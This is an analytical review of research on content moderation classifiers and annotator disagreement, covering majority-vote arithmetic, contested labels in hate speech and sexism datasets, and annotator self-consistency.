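Samory also looked for never-reviewed comments that could stand in for approved ones when researchers have no access to approvals. Comments with the lowest scores from other users worked best. Training on these raised the share of approved comments that the classifier recognized from 46% to 54%, but overall accuracy only from 58% to 59%. Training on real approvals worked much better, but still gave only 66% accuracy. Samory had left out disputed cases, so they can't explain the remaining errors. But a single moderator may have judged many of the other cases, so some of those labels could still be contestable.

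### What newer models have changed

A language model can distinguish "you idiot" from "scrolling like an idiot", but a classifier that only counts words can't. If the language model works from written rules, it also doesn't have to be trained on comments that nobody reviewed. Yet the best macro-F1 in Alipour and colleagues' tests, 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, is no better than the 66% accuracy of Samory's word counts with the right training data. The comparison is loose because the studies used different measures and mostly different samples, but it suggests that training on a community's own approvals can help as much as using a much larger model. Zhan and colleagues combined both advantages by training a language model on a community's decisions.

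Newer tests can still have the old problem with their data. *PluRule* counts a comment as following the rules if no moderator responded to it. These comments come from the same posts as the violations, so the two kinds are probably more alike than in Samory's data. But Jev's results on this test may still overstate how well it would do in a moderation queue, where a user or filter has already flagged most of the harmless comments.

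Newer models can also flag heated comments that the rules allow. Samory's classifiers tended to wrongly remove approved comments that contained "you", and Haiku 5.5 also flags comments with that word too often. Before using such a model, a community could test it on comments that its moderators have already approved and count how many it would remove.

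## Do models err where annotators disagree?

Moderation logs are hard to get, so many researchers pay several people to label each comment and treat the majority label as correct. Models match the majority label much less often on contested items, where the annotators did not all choose the same label. Even a perfect model would do worse on these items, because the majority label depends more on which annotators happened to vote. The gap alone therefore does not show that contestable labels cause most of the errors, and researchers still need to measure how much error is left after allowing for this effect.

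### What voting alone produces

Suppose 60% of competent annotators would call a certain comment toxic, and three of them label it independently. All three label it "toxic" with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority label is "toxic" 64.8% of the time. An ideal predictor, which always gives the answer most annotators would give, labels the comment "toxic" and is scored as wrong the other 35.2% of the time.

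The ideal predictor's agreement with the majority vote rises slowly as annotators are added. It is 68.3% with five annotators and 75.3% with eleven, and reaching 98% takes about a hundred.

In a dataset consisting only of such comments, every comment would be equally contestable, but the votes would vary by chance, so a researcher could still sort the comments by how far the annotators agreed.

| Vote | Share of comments | Ideal predictor is right |
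|---|---|---|
| Three annotators, 3–0 | 28.0% | 77% |
| Three annotators, 2–1 | 72.0% | 60% |
| Five annotators, 5–0 | 8.8% | 88% |
| Five annotators, 4–1 | 33.6% | 77% |
| Five annotators, 3–2 | 57.6% | 60% |

When three annotators split two to one, two opposite votes cancel out and the remaining vote decides the label. The ideal predictor matches that vote 60% of the time, so its accuracy on contested comments is 60%, which is 17 percentage points lower than on unanimous ones, even though all comments in this dataset are equally hard.

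The same reasoning limits how many errors luck can cause on unanimous comments. The worst case is a comment that divides annotators exactly in half. It gets a two-to-one vote three quarters of the time and a unanimous vote one quarter of the time. So for every three contested comments, at most one evenly divided comment ends up among the unanimous ones, and the ideal predictor gets half of those wrong. If a share *S* of all comments is contested, its error rate on unanimous comments is at most

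*S* / (6(1 − *S*))

When a third of the comments are contested, this limit is about 8%. If a model's error rate on unanimous comments is much higher, something else must be causing the extra errors. The formula assumes three independent votes and two possible labels.

### Three votes per post

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports this gap in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. A BERT model trained on the majority labels correctly classified 80.1% of the unanimous test posts but only 57.9% of the contested ones. About half of the test posts were contested, so the model's overall accuracy of 69.1% is roughly the average of two very different rates.

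The model's 57.9% accuracy on contested posts doesn't show how much room it had to improve. An ideal predictor would get 60% if each of these posts divided annotators 60 to 40, but it would do better if most divided them 80 to 20 and one of the three voters happened to come from the minority. Three votes per post aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

The researchers also tried two training methods that preserve the annotators' disagreement. With soft labels, the model learns from the share of votes for each label, so a post that two of three annotators called hateful counts as two-thirds hateful. Accuracy on contested posts barely changed, at 57.7%. The other method gave the model a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the outputs into a prediction. Accuracy rose to 82.6% on unanimous posts but fell to 54.5% on contested ones. On contested posts with the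 majority label "offensive", it fell from 45.4% to 24.5%.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem is structural and that researchers have to fix it when they collect the labels. The voting arithmetic partly supports them, since no training method can predict which annotators happened to label a post. But it also makes the failure of soft labels unsurprising, because soft labels can teach a model how divided people are, while accuracy only measures whether the model predicts the majority label. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that the method with separate outputs had a further handicap, because averaging all the outputs turns them back into something like a majority vote.

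Of the 950 contested test posts, 405 (42.6%) had votes only for "hate speech" and "offensive". The researchers infer that annotators set different thresholds for hate, and support this by comparing the words annotators highlighted as reasons. However, these posts were not especially hard for the model. It classified 59.5% of them correctly, compared with roughly 57% of the other contested posts, judging by the published figures.

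Whether such a split matters also depends on the decision a moderator has to make. If a community removes both hateful and offensive posts, the 405 posts are no longer contested, because all three annotators chose a label that leads to removal. The contested share of the test set then falls from 49% to 28%. A platform that bans only hate speech would still have to decide whether to remove each of the 405 posts.

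The model errs on 20% of unanimous posts, but luck could account for an error rate of up to 16%, because so many HateXplain posts are contested. This limit comes from applying the formula to three labels as an approximation. Luck probably accounts for much less, but a dataset with fewer contested items gives a clearer answer about whether the errors have another cause.

### Five votes per tweet

People have long disagreed about such labels. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues asked 56 people to judge 20 German tweets about refugees, collected in 2016. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the question and on whether people had read a definition of hate speech.

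In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five crowdworkers label each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. The F1 score of a BERT model was 0.86 on tweets with unanimous labels, 0.77 on tweets with one dissenting vote, and 0.57 on tweets that split the crowdworkers three to two.

Large language models show the same pattern on these tweets. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, tested twelve without training them on the task. GPT-4o classified 94% of the unanimous tweets correctly, 81% of those with one dissenter, and 60% of those that split three to two. The table's figures for an ideal predictor are similar, at 88%, 77% and 60%, but they assume that every tweet divides annotators 60 to 40. That can't be true of these tweets, because only 9% of the votes would then have been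 unanimous, and 42% were.

Increasing model size raised scores more on tweets where annotators agreed. On unanimous tweets, Llama 3 scored 91% with 70 billion parameters and 86% with 8 billion. On tweets that split annotators three to two, it scored 58% and 55%. This would be expected if the labels of the most contested tweets leave a model little to learn. These models are now old, but a test of a much newer one, described below, shows a similar gap.

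However, even labels decided by one vote must often reflect something in the text that a model can learn. When Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier only on tweets whose annotators had split three to two, its F1 score was 0.64. When they replaced those labels with random ones and trained it again, the score fell to 0.51.

Annotators can also disagree about a tweet because they lack context, rather than because its label is contestable. The researchers read the tweets that had split annotators three to two and found that many needed more context, such as "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!", which the crowdworkers saw without its thread. Others expressed general anger or asked rhetorical questions, and context may help less with these. The gap between agreed and contested tweets therefore reflects both unclear text and differences of judgment, and the researchers don't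 report how common each type of tweet was.

The mix of easy and contested items also affects a model's overall score. In a 2020 competition on offensive tweets, most systems had an F1 score above 0.90. Leonardelli and colleagues had a sample of the test tweets labeled again and found that annotators agreed unanimously on 76% of them. The systems averaged 0.92 on those tweets, but 0.66 on the 10% where annotators split three to two.

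### Newer models on Arabic comments

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) is the most informative recent study. It uses 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, mostly from videos about marriage, dress, work and the roles of men and women. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of all comments. Carelessness is an unlikely reason, because the annotators did very well on clear test comments and mostly gave the same label when they saw a comment again.

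The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which received the annotators' definition of sexism and a few examples, with two Arabic versions of BERT that they had trained on the comments. They tested each model on four test sets, one for each of three dialects and one that combined them. The models misclassified about 30–45% of the contested comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones. The difference was statistically significant for every model on every test set.

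Bazaid and Zubiaga note that when three annotators split two to one on a comment, one picked at random disagrees with the majority one time in three. The models' error rates on these contested comments are of the same order, so the researchers attribute much of this error to real disagreement among the annotators. That seems right, but the one-in-three figure follows from the definition of a two-to-one vote and doesn't measure how contestable the comments are. It also describes annotators whose own votes helped decide the majority label. If a comment divides people 60 to 40, a fourth annotator would disagree with a two-to-one majority 48% of the time. Some of the models may therefore match the majority on contested comments about as well as another native speaker would.

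With 34.1% of comments contested, an ideal predictor would be wrong about at most 9% of the unanimous ones. Most of the measured error rates were higher than that. However, the same three people labeled all the comments in a given dialect. If they happened to share an attitude that is unusual among speakers of that dialect, they would agree on labels that most other speakers would reject.

On the combined test set of 1,347 comments, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged about 206 and missed 64. Its error rate was about 20 points higher on contested comments, which works out to roughly 34%, compared with 14% on unanimous ones. But there were about twice as many unanimous comments, so about half of all its errors fell on comments that all three annotators had judged alike.

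Weaker models can err nearly as often where people agree as where they don't. Four smaller language models built for Arabic flagged 27–52% of the comments that no annotator considered sexist. On the combined test set, their error rates were only 7 to 13 percentage points higher for contested comments than for agreed ones, and on the Egyptian comments the gap was close to zero or reversed. A large gap between contested and agreed items therefore partly reflects that a model handles the clear cases fairly well.

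Neither soft labels nor separate outputs for each annotator clearly changed the BERT models' macro-F1 in any of 16 comparisons. Soft labels brought the predicted probabilities closer to the annotators' votes on most sets of contested comments, but usually moved them further away on unanimous ones. Soft labels apparently made the models' predictions less confident in general, without the models reliably learning which comments people would dispute.

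### Similar scores, opposite errors

On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.80 and the BERT models had 0.76 and 0.77. Despite these similar scores, they made different kinds of errors. The ranges in this table cover the four test sets.

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | BERT models |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged for each comment with the majority label "sexist" | 1.14–1.49 | 0.91–1.10 |
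| Share of errors that were wrongly flagged comments | 71–86% | 42–58% |
| Comments missed although all three annotators called them sexist | 3–11% | 12–26% |

If contestable labels were the only cause of errors, good models would not differ in this way. They would all give the more popular answer to every comment, so they would all be wrong about the same comments, those where most of the three annotators happened to hold the less popular view. When two models disagree, one of them must be giving the less popular answer, unless opinion is evenly split.

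GPT and BERT models often erred on different comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga ran GPT-5.6 Terra with and without examples and compared both versions with the two BERT models. On 197 of the 1,347 comments, both versions of GPT were right and both BERT models were wrong, or the other way round.

The largest of these groups is the 89 comments that only GPT wrongly flagged. The researchers classed 35 of them as religious advice about modesty and similar matters. In one, an Egyptian commenter wrote that "the hijab is an obligation for us as Muslim women". All three annotators judged this not sexist, and they were also unanimous about 22 of the other 34. Another 22 of the 89 comments were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law. The researchers can't tell whether GPT is biased against religious content or interprets gender norms differently from the annotators.

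A mismatch between definitions of sexism explains only a small part of GPT's over-flagging. The researchers tested GPT with the annotators' definition and with a broader one that covered sexism against anyone. GPT wrongly flagged about 13% fewer comments with the annotators' definition, mainly because it stopped flagging criticism of men.

The BERT models missed 73 sexist comments that both versions of GPT caught, and the annotators had been unanimous about 35 of these. In many, a generalization made up only part of the comment. In one, a pharmacist claimed that "most psychiatric medication is taken by spinsters and divorced women". Others told women what their duties were without insulting them. The BERT models were trained on only about 1,500 comments per dialect, and such comments contain few words that mark them as sexist.

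The 48 comments that all four systems got wrong include the best candidates for contestable labels, such as 11 derogatory generalizations about women that the majority of annotators labeled "not sexist". The researchers found 19 such comments across all the errors they examined, and one of the three annotators had called 14 of them sexist. A model that flags such a comment agrees with that annotator but is counted as wrong. Missing context also played a part. Of the 14 sexist comments that all four systems missed, 6 were sexist only in light of the video or the thread. These counts are rough because only one person sorted the errors into categories.

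The votes on hijab advice and on the pharmacist's comment were unanimous, so contestable labels probably don't explain many of the errors on them. A general tendency to flag too much or too little explains these errors better. Older language models also tended to flag too much. The models that Lu and colleagues tested were right about only 46% of the tweets that annotators had judged not offensive by three votes to two. On a closely divided item, even a small tendency like this can decide the answer, so a model's errors there don't have to come from misunderstanding the text.

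### The score depends on the panel

The same tendency makes a model look better or worse depending on who labels the test. Two of the Moroccan annotators called 53% and 54% of the test comments sexist, while the third called 35% sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the first two on 83% and 85% of comments, but with the third on 73%. One of the BERT models agreed with each of the three on 75–76% of comments.

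If the researchers had recruited two people like the third annotator, GPT's score would probably have been lower and the BERT model might have come out ahead, even with both models unchanged. This effect of annotator choice is not limited to Moroccan Arabic. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2025) examined about 220,000 annotations from five datasets of offensive language. Language models agreed more with annotators who were more sensitive to offense. This sensitivity, the difficulty of the text and the agreement within groups explained more of the variation than the annotators' demographic traits did.

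### Can paid annotators stand in for moderators?

Almost all of these labels come from people researchers paid to answer a question about toxicity, hate or sexism. Moderators instead decide whether a comment may stay in a particular community. The earlier comparison of offensive tweets with Reddit removals showed that most removed comments aren't offensive, so the two tasks overlap only partly.

Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025), in *PerspectiveMod*, asked crowdworkers and five people with experience in moderation or moderation research whether the same 225 comments needed moderation. The comments came from a civic website with professional moderators and from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit for civil debate. The five experienced people judged all of the comments except a few they skipped. The crowdworkers judged them in batches, with an average of 6.5 crowdworkers per comment. Both groups saw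 each comment with its topic and the comment before it.

The experts flagged fewer than 30% of the comments. The crowdworkers varied far more, and some flagged up to 90%. Three quarters of all annotators wanted a moderator to step in on the sarcastic comment "I apologise for not being up to your standards." A third wanted moderation for a comment suggesting that the city set up a car-sharing service, though the comment breaks no obvious rule.

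Crowdworkers and experts also seemed to react to different things. Misinformation, disrespect and inappropriate language best predicted whether crowdworkers would flag a comment, while how constructive the comment was best predicted whether experts would. Crowdworkers who had moderated before were less likely than other crowdworkers to flag misinformation. A program trained on the crowdworkers' labels would therefore probably intervene more often than these experts, and partly in response to different things.

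But the experts hardly agreed with each other either. Their kappa was 0.055, while the crowdworkers' kappa ranged from −0.095 to 0.221 across batches. If the experts flagged a quarter of the comments on average, this kappa means that two experts disagreed on about 35% of the comments. If they had each flagged a quarter at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%.

Vecchi and colleagues studied moderation in a broad sense, which includes keeping people on topic and helping them improve their arguments, so their results don't show that moderators' decisions to remove comments are almost random. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a mediocre comment would benefit from help. The experts also weren't a team with shared rules. The researchers recruited them over nine months, only one through Reddit and others from civic platforms, universities and a professional association of facilitators.

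The comparison between the groups is also imperfect. The crowdworkers got tutorials on moderation, while the experts saw a chart of the features that had led a model to select each comment. These differences could have affected how often each group flagged comments.

Experience in moderation evidently doesn't guarantee agreement. The researchers who labeled Bluesky posts under that platform's policy reached a kappa of 0.81, and the Arabic annotators, who worked from detailed guidelines with examples, reached 0.53. These figures come from very different material, but they suggest that a narrow question and shared instructions matter at least as much as who the annotators are. Paid annotators could be a reasonable substitute for moderators if they saw the thread, learned the community's rules and past decisions, and judged whether to remove a comment. They are a much poorer substitute when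 they label isolated sentences for general toxicity.

The share of contested items in these datasets isn't a reliable estimate for moderation either, because researchers often choose items they expect to be difficult. Leonardelli and colleagues selected many tweets because their classifiers disagreed on them. As a result, 28% of the tweets in their dataset split the annotators three to two, but they estimate that only 12% of the tweets they originally collected would have. The share in a moderation queue, which consists mostly of flagged comments, could be closer to 28% than to 12%, but none of these studies had several moderators from one community judge the same queue.

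## Can a labelling mistake be told apart from a difference of judgement?

When two annotators call a comment toxic and a third doesn't, the third may have misread it or clicked the wrong button. They may also have a higher threshold for toxicity or have understood the comment differently. Misreadings and misclicks are slips, which the annotator would correct on noticing them, whereas a difference in threshold or interpretation can make the label contestable. Researchers can estimate roughly how common slips are in a dataset, but showing that a particular vote was a slip is much harder.

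### Three kinds of noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe three ways in which human judgments vary. Level noise means that some people are stricter than others on average. Pattern noise means that people react differently to particular cases, even if they are equally strict overall. For example, one annotator may be hard on insults and lenient on sexual jokes, and another the reverse. Occasion noise means that the same person judges the same case differently at different times, perhaps because of tiredness or mood.

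Slips belong to occasion noise, different thresholds mostly to level noise, and different readings to pattern noise. The match isn't exact, because an annotator who doesn't know a slang term may make the same mistake every time they see it. Someone who finds a comment borderline may also change their answer without being mistaken either time.

Two simple tests are to ask annotators for the label again after a few weeks and to have them review their own reasons. Labelling mistakes should produce different results from differences of judgement.

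| Why the annotator chose a different label | Label on a second occasion | Own reason, reviewed later |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually changes | Rejects it |
| Borderline for this annotator | Often changes | May accept reasons for both labels |
| Different threshold | Stays the same | Stands by it |
| Different reading | Usually stays the same | Stands by it, unless somebody points out the other reading |

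### Asking the same person again

Self-consistency is how often a person who labels the same item twice gives it the same label both times. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured it in their study of sexism in Arabic comments by mixing 96 comments from earlier batches into later ones. On average, annotators repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time.

This gives a slip rate if one assumes that annotators have a settled opinion about every comment and accidentally give the opposite label with probability *e*. Two labels from the same person differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this to 6.6% gives an *e* of about 3.4%. If three annotators share the same settled opinion, their vote splits unless none of them slips or all of them do. The probability of a split is

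1 − (1 − *e*)³ − *e*³ = 3*e*(1 − *e*) ≈ 9.9%

The annotators split on 34.1% of the comments. Even without any labelling mistakes, at least 24% of the comments would still have been contested, so mistakes alone can't explain most of the disagreement.

In this formula, the share of split votes is always one and a half times the share of labels that people change, so it doesn't matter whether slips fall evenly on all comments or mostly on hard ones, as long as the repeated comments are a fair sample. But the slips must be independent. If a confusing sentence misleads all three annotators, they make the same mistake and the vote is unanimous. Annotators may also have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

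The sample is also small. Three people relabeled each of the 96 comments, so the 6.6% comes from about 19 changed labels out of 288. Allowing for sampling error, slips could split about 6% to 15% of the votes, which is still less than half of the observed share.

The majority label changed on four of the 96 comments. If the annotators had disagreed only through slips, we would expect fewer than one such change, because two people would have to slip on the same comment. Most of the four comments had probably already divided the annotators, so a single changed vote was enough to reverse the majority.

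Some of the changed labels may not be accidents. On hidden test comments with an obvious answer, annotators were wrong only 1.7% of the time, about half the estimated slip rate. People apparently change their labels more often on less obvious comments, where they may not have had a settled opinion.

### Less consistent annotators

Other studies have found much lower self-consistency. For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked German speakers fluent in English to judge whether 96 texts were hateful, and again at least two weeks later. The 22 participants who passed every attention check agreed with their own earlier labels 74.5% of the time and with each other 64.2% of the time.

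By the same arithmetic, the participants' slip rate was 15%, which alone would split 38% of three-person votes. Even a program that predicted each participant's settled opinion perfectly would fail to match 15% of their labels.

Half of the texts came back in the other language, but translation doesn't explain the inconsistency, since participants were slightly less consistent on texts that came back in the same language. One participant repeated only 20% of their labels. Guessing would have matched about 50%, so this person may have confused the two answer options, whose order the researchers had shuffled. Without this participant, the average consistency would be about 77%.

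Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, chose items that had divided earlier annotators, including 50 tweets from Leonardelli and colleagues' study of offensive language. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled the items twice, two weeks apart. This table compares how often people disagreed with themselves and with each other in the three studies. The second figure for the Arabic comments is two thirds of 34.1%, because two of the three pairs of annotators disagree in a two-to-one vote.

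| Material | Same person, different labels | Two people, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic comments, sexist or not | 6.6% | 22.7% |
| English and German texts, hateful or not | 25.5% | 35.8% |
| Tweets chosen for disagreement, offensive or not | 25.6% | 31.7% |

If people disagreed with each other no more often than with their own earlier votes, there would be no evidence of lasting differences between them. The two rates are fairly close for the tweets, so many of the split votes could have come out differently if the same people had voted on another day.

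The Arabic annotators had passed pilot rounds and worked from guidelines that illustrated eight types of sexism. The participants in the hate speech study had a one-sentence definition and two examples, because the researchers wanted to see the participants' own views. These differences in preparation may explain part of the gap in self-consistency, and the choice of difficult tweets probably explains some of it too.

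Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the inconsistency, since all 22 participants in the hate speech study had passed the attention checks. They also tended to disagree with each other more on the texts they judged less consistently (correlation 0.62), which fits with people being unsure about the same borderline texts.

Few researchers check whether annotators give the same item the same label twice. Among more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 that reported this self-consistency. More than half of these were about machine translation, and one was about abusive language.

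### Stricter people and different priorities

To check whether the lasting differences come from thresholds, which self-consistency doesn't show, one can compare how often each annotator uses a label. Suppose three annotators rank all comments from least to most sexist in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. They will disagree on exactly the comments between the strictest and most lenient lines. The share of comments they disagree on will equal the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which they call comments sexist.

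Bazaid and Zubiaga publish these rates for each group of annotators, so it is possible to check.

| Annotators | Comments called sexist, most lenient to strictest | Contested if only thresholds differed | Actually contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi | 36.7–49.2% | 12.5% | 37.8% |
| Egyptian | 32.4–36.2% | 3.8% | 29.5% |
| Moroccan | 33.2–55.3% | 22.1% | 34.8% |

In the Moroccan group, differences in how strict the annotators were could explain well over half of the contested comments. The Egyptian annotators were almost as strict as one another, yet they split on nearly 30% of the comments. Labelling mistakes might account for about ten of those percentage points. Most of the rest must be pattern noise, meaning the annotators objected to different comments.

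Telling the strictest Moroccan annotator to be more lenient could remove many split votes, but the same advice would do little for the Egyptian group. To reduce their disagreement, the Egyptian annotators would have to discuss which kinds of comment they consider sexist, and they might still not agree.

### Asking for reasons

A person can make the same mistake every time, so researchers have also looked at annotators' reasons. In VariErr, the study of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Weber-Genzel and colleagues let annotators choose more than one label and had them write a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the annotators reviewed all 1,933 reasons without seeing who had written them and judged whether each made sense for its label.

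When annotators reviewed their own reasons a month later, they failed to uphold 11.4% of them. They had originally given each of the 500 sentence pairs an average of 1.76 different labels, or 878 in total. Of these, 129 (14.7%) counted as mistakes because nobody who had chosen them upheld their own reason. Removing the mistakes raised Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement, from 0.35 to 0.50, but only reduced the average number of labels per pair to 1.50. Much of the variation therefore consisted of labels that annotators still defended on review.

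One pair of sentences shows how hard it can be to define a mistake. The first said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. Two others had pointed out that the text gives only the lowest price. On review, the first annotator rejected the original reason and considered the label a mistake, but two colleagues, a majority of the others, accepted the reason.

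Annotators saw each other's reasons, so a good argument may have led some to change their minds about a label that wasn't a mistake. The procedure is also slow. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, which adds up to roughly 20 minutes of work per sentence pair.

The researchers tested whether a language model could find the mistakes more cheaply. They gave GPT-4 the sentences, labels and reasons, and asked it to estimate how likely each reason was to make sense. Its average precision was 31.3 out of 100, compared with 46.5 for the other annotators' verdicts. But 46 of the 100 labels that GPT-4 rated most doubtful were mistakes, almost as many as the 47 for the human verdicts.

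At least 43 of the 54 labels that GPT-4 wrongly flagged as mistakes were valid labels for pairs with more than one valid label. GPT-4 was therefore fairly good at finding disputed labels but often couldn't tell mistakes from valid minority answers. It dates from 2023, and current models may well do better.

VariErr did not involve moderation decisions, but a similar procedure could work for moderators, who would write down why they removed a comment and review their reasons later. This should catch misreadings and overlooked context. If one moderator removed an insult for being uncivil and a colleague approved it, both would probably still defend their decisions, which would be good evidence that the label is contestable.

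A quicker method is to break the question into parts. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Rahman, Murthy and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether a tweet contained derogatory language or incited violence, which group it targeted, and finally whether it was hateful. In 94.5% of cases, the final answer followed from the earlier ones. Some of the exceptions were pornographic tweets that annotators had called hateful without naming a target.

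After the researchers discarded the inconsistent cases, annotators still agreed only 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16. In the remaining cases, each annotator's final answer followed from their earlier ones, so they must have disagreed about whether the language was derogatory or whom it targeted. The test found contradictions within one person's answers, but an annotator who had misread a tweet could easily give wrong answers that were consistent.

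### Comparing the words people highlighted

The annotators of HateXplain also highlighted the words that justified their label. Muhumuza and colleagues used these highlights to test whether disagreement came from careless reading. They took posts on which annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", and measured how much each pair of annotators' highlights overlapped. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words both annotators highlighted divided by the number highlighted by at least one of them.

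In 73.1% of pairs with different labels, the overlap between highlighted words was at least 0.3, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. The researchers infer that annotators mostly read the posts similarly but set different thresholds for hate. But an overlap of 0.3 doesn't require much agreement. Two people who each highlight six words and share only three have an overlap of 0.33.

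It is more useful to compare pairs who chose different labels with pairs who chose the same label. Average overlap was 0.586 for the pairs who disagreed and 0.568 for those who agreed, and the difference was not statistically significant. If one member of a disagreeing pair had often overlooked the important words, the disagreeing pairs should have overlapped less, so this is some evidence that inattentive reading does not explain the disagreements.

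The highlighted words reveal little about other causes of disagreement. If a post contains a slur, nearly everyone will highlight it, including someone who missed that the writer was quoting or joking. An annotator who reads the post carefully and then clicks the wrong label will also highlight the right words. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post, they can't separate different thresholds from noise. Asking annotators to say in a few words what the writer meant would better test whether they had read the post the same way.

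### Correcting a model's score for slips

Researchers can also use estimates of annotators' self-consistency to score a model. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates this consistency from a dataset with several labels per item and uses it to separate stable opinions from noise. It then compares each model prediction with the stable opinions of individual annotators.

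A simplified version with a single slip rate shows how the correction works. If a share *q* of people really consider a comment toxic, the expected share of "toxic" votes is *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*. Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (observed share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

Suppose 20% of the votes on a comment are "toxic" and a model answers "not toxic". The model is right when scored against the majority. But *q* is about 18% at the Arabic annotators' slip rate of 3.4%, so the model disagrees with nearly one person in five. At the 15% slip rate from the hate speech study, *q* is only 7%. The corrected score depends heavily on the estimate of self-consistency. A single slip rate for all comments is also unrealistic, because people change their labels more often on borderline ones.

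Gordon and colleagues found that their correction lowered a model's score for detecting toxic comments from 0.95 to 0.73. The score, ROC AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gordon told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that near-perfect scores lead some people to treat such models as a black box for testing toxicity.

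The model's predictions stayed the same, so the fall to 0.73 doesn't mean that it made that many more mistakes. No single answer can satisfy people with opposite stable opinions. Measuring how much of the shortfall is due to the model would require scoring an ideal predictor in the same way. The gap between the two scores would be error that neither slips nor differences of opinion can explain.

### Sorting disagreements by cause

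In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) proposed four categories for the causes of disagreement between annotators: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. They applied these categories by hand to part of a dataset of offensive tweets. More careful annotation would reduce only the disagreement caused by sloppiness.

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys the literature on toxicity and identifies a different set of causes: differences between raters, problems with the text, unclear instructions and true randomness. Differences between raters include honest differences of opinion, but also errors by workers who lie about where they live to get better-paid tasks and then misunderstand local expressions. People's beliefs also change over time, so a rater who labels the same text differently after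 several years may not have made a mistake either time. This is a reason not to wait too long before testing self-consistency.

Zhang and colleagues also apply the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty to raters. Disagreement among raters is reducible if it shrinks when they get more context, expertise or time. Researchers can test this by experiment, without guessing what the raters were thinking.

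Even specialists are unreliable at guessing whether an item is subjective or ambiguous. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is subjective if people disagree with each other but each gives the same label when asked again, and ambiguous or difficult if people also change their own labels. To check this, two researchers with postdoctoral experience sorted the items into "subjective", "ambiguous" and "straightforward". Their agreement (kappa) was 0.26 for offensive language and 0.02 for a task about what words refer to. Even after they resolved their disagreements, the categories had no significant relationship with how consistently crowdworkers had labeled the items.

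The proposal may be wrong, or the two researchers may have been poor judges of ambiguity. The study, with 16 annotators and 50 items per task, was also too small to rule out a modest relationship. Whichever explanation is right, a table of causes that one or two people compiled by reading disputed comments deserves caution. Asking annotators for their reasons as they label is probably more reliable.

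### Is lasting disagreement legitimate or just unexplained?

When people repeat their labels, defend their reasons and still disagree, many researchers regard the disagreement as legitimate variation that a majority vote wrongly hides. Zhang and colleagues argue that such disagreement is central to judging toxicity, because there may be no correct label. Muhumuza and colleagues describe the outvoted labels in HateXplain as minority values. But Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein consider lasting differences a defect when an organization makes the decision, because the outcome then depends on who happened to handle the case.

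One argument that labellers' disagreements are differences of judgement rather than mistakes is that they follow differences between the labellers themselves. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) found that annotators' age and personality were related to how they judged hate speech. However, each of the 170 participants rated only one hateful and one neutral post, so we can't tell whether some people are stricter in general or reacted to those particular posts.

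In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) tested this idea on four larger datasets. Their measure of polarization is 0 when ratings cluster around one value and rises towards 1 when they form two separate peaks. For example, if a comment polarizes annotators because men and women see it differently, the polarization should disappear within each group. Gender and race consistently explained some of the polarization across the datasets. The differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious people.

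But some comments stayed polarized no matter how the researchers grouped the annotators, even when they tried every possible group of three or more. They call this inherent polarization. It appeared in the two datasets with about five annotators per comment but not in the two with 70 or more.

This contrast comes largely from the difference in the number of annotators. Under the published formula, three people who gave the same rating form a group without polarization. Any 70 people choosing from a handful of ratings will include three who agree, but five people may not. The finding mainly shows that five ratings are too few to explain a dispute. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also consider this explanation, and estimate that up to 20 annotators per comment are enough for reliable results.

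Knowing that a disagreement follows group lines, or that it doesn't, isn't enough to tell whether it is legitimate. A whole group can share a misunderstanding, for example if its members don't know how another community uses a word, and one person can have a well-considered opinion that nobody else in the sample shares.

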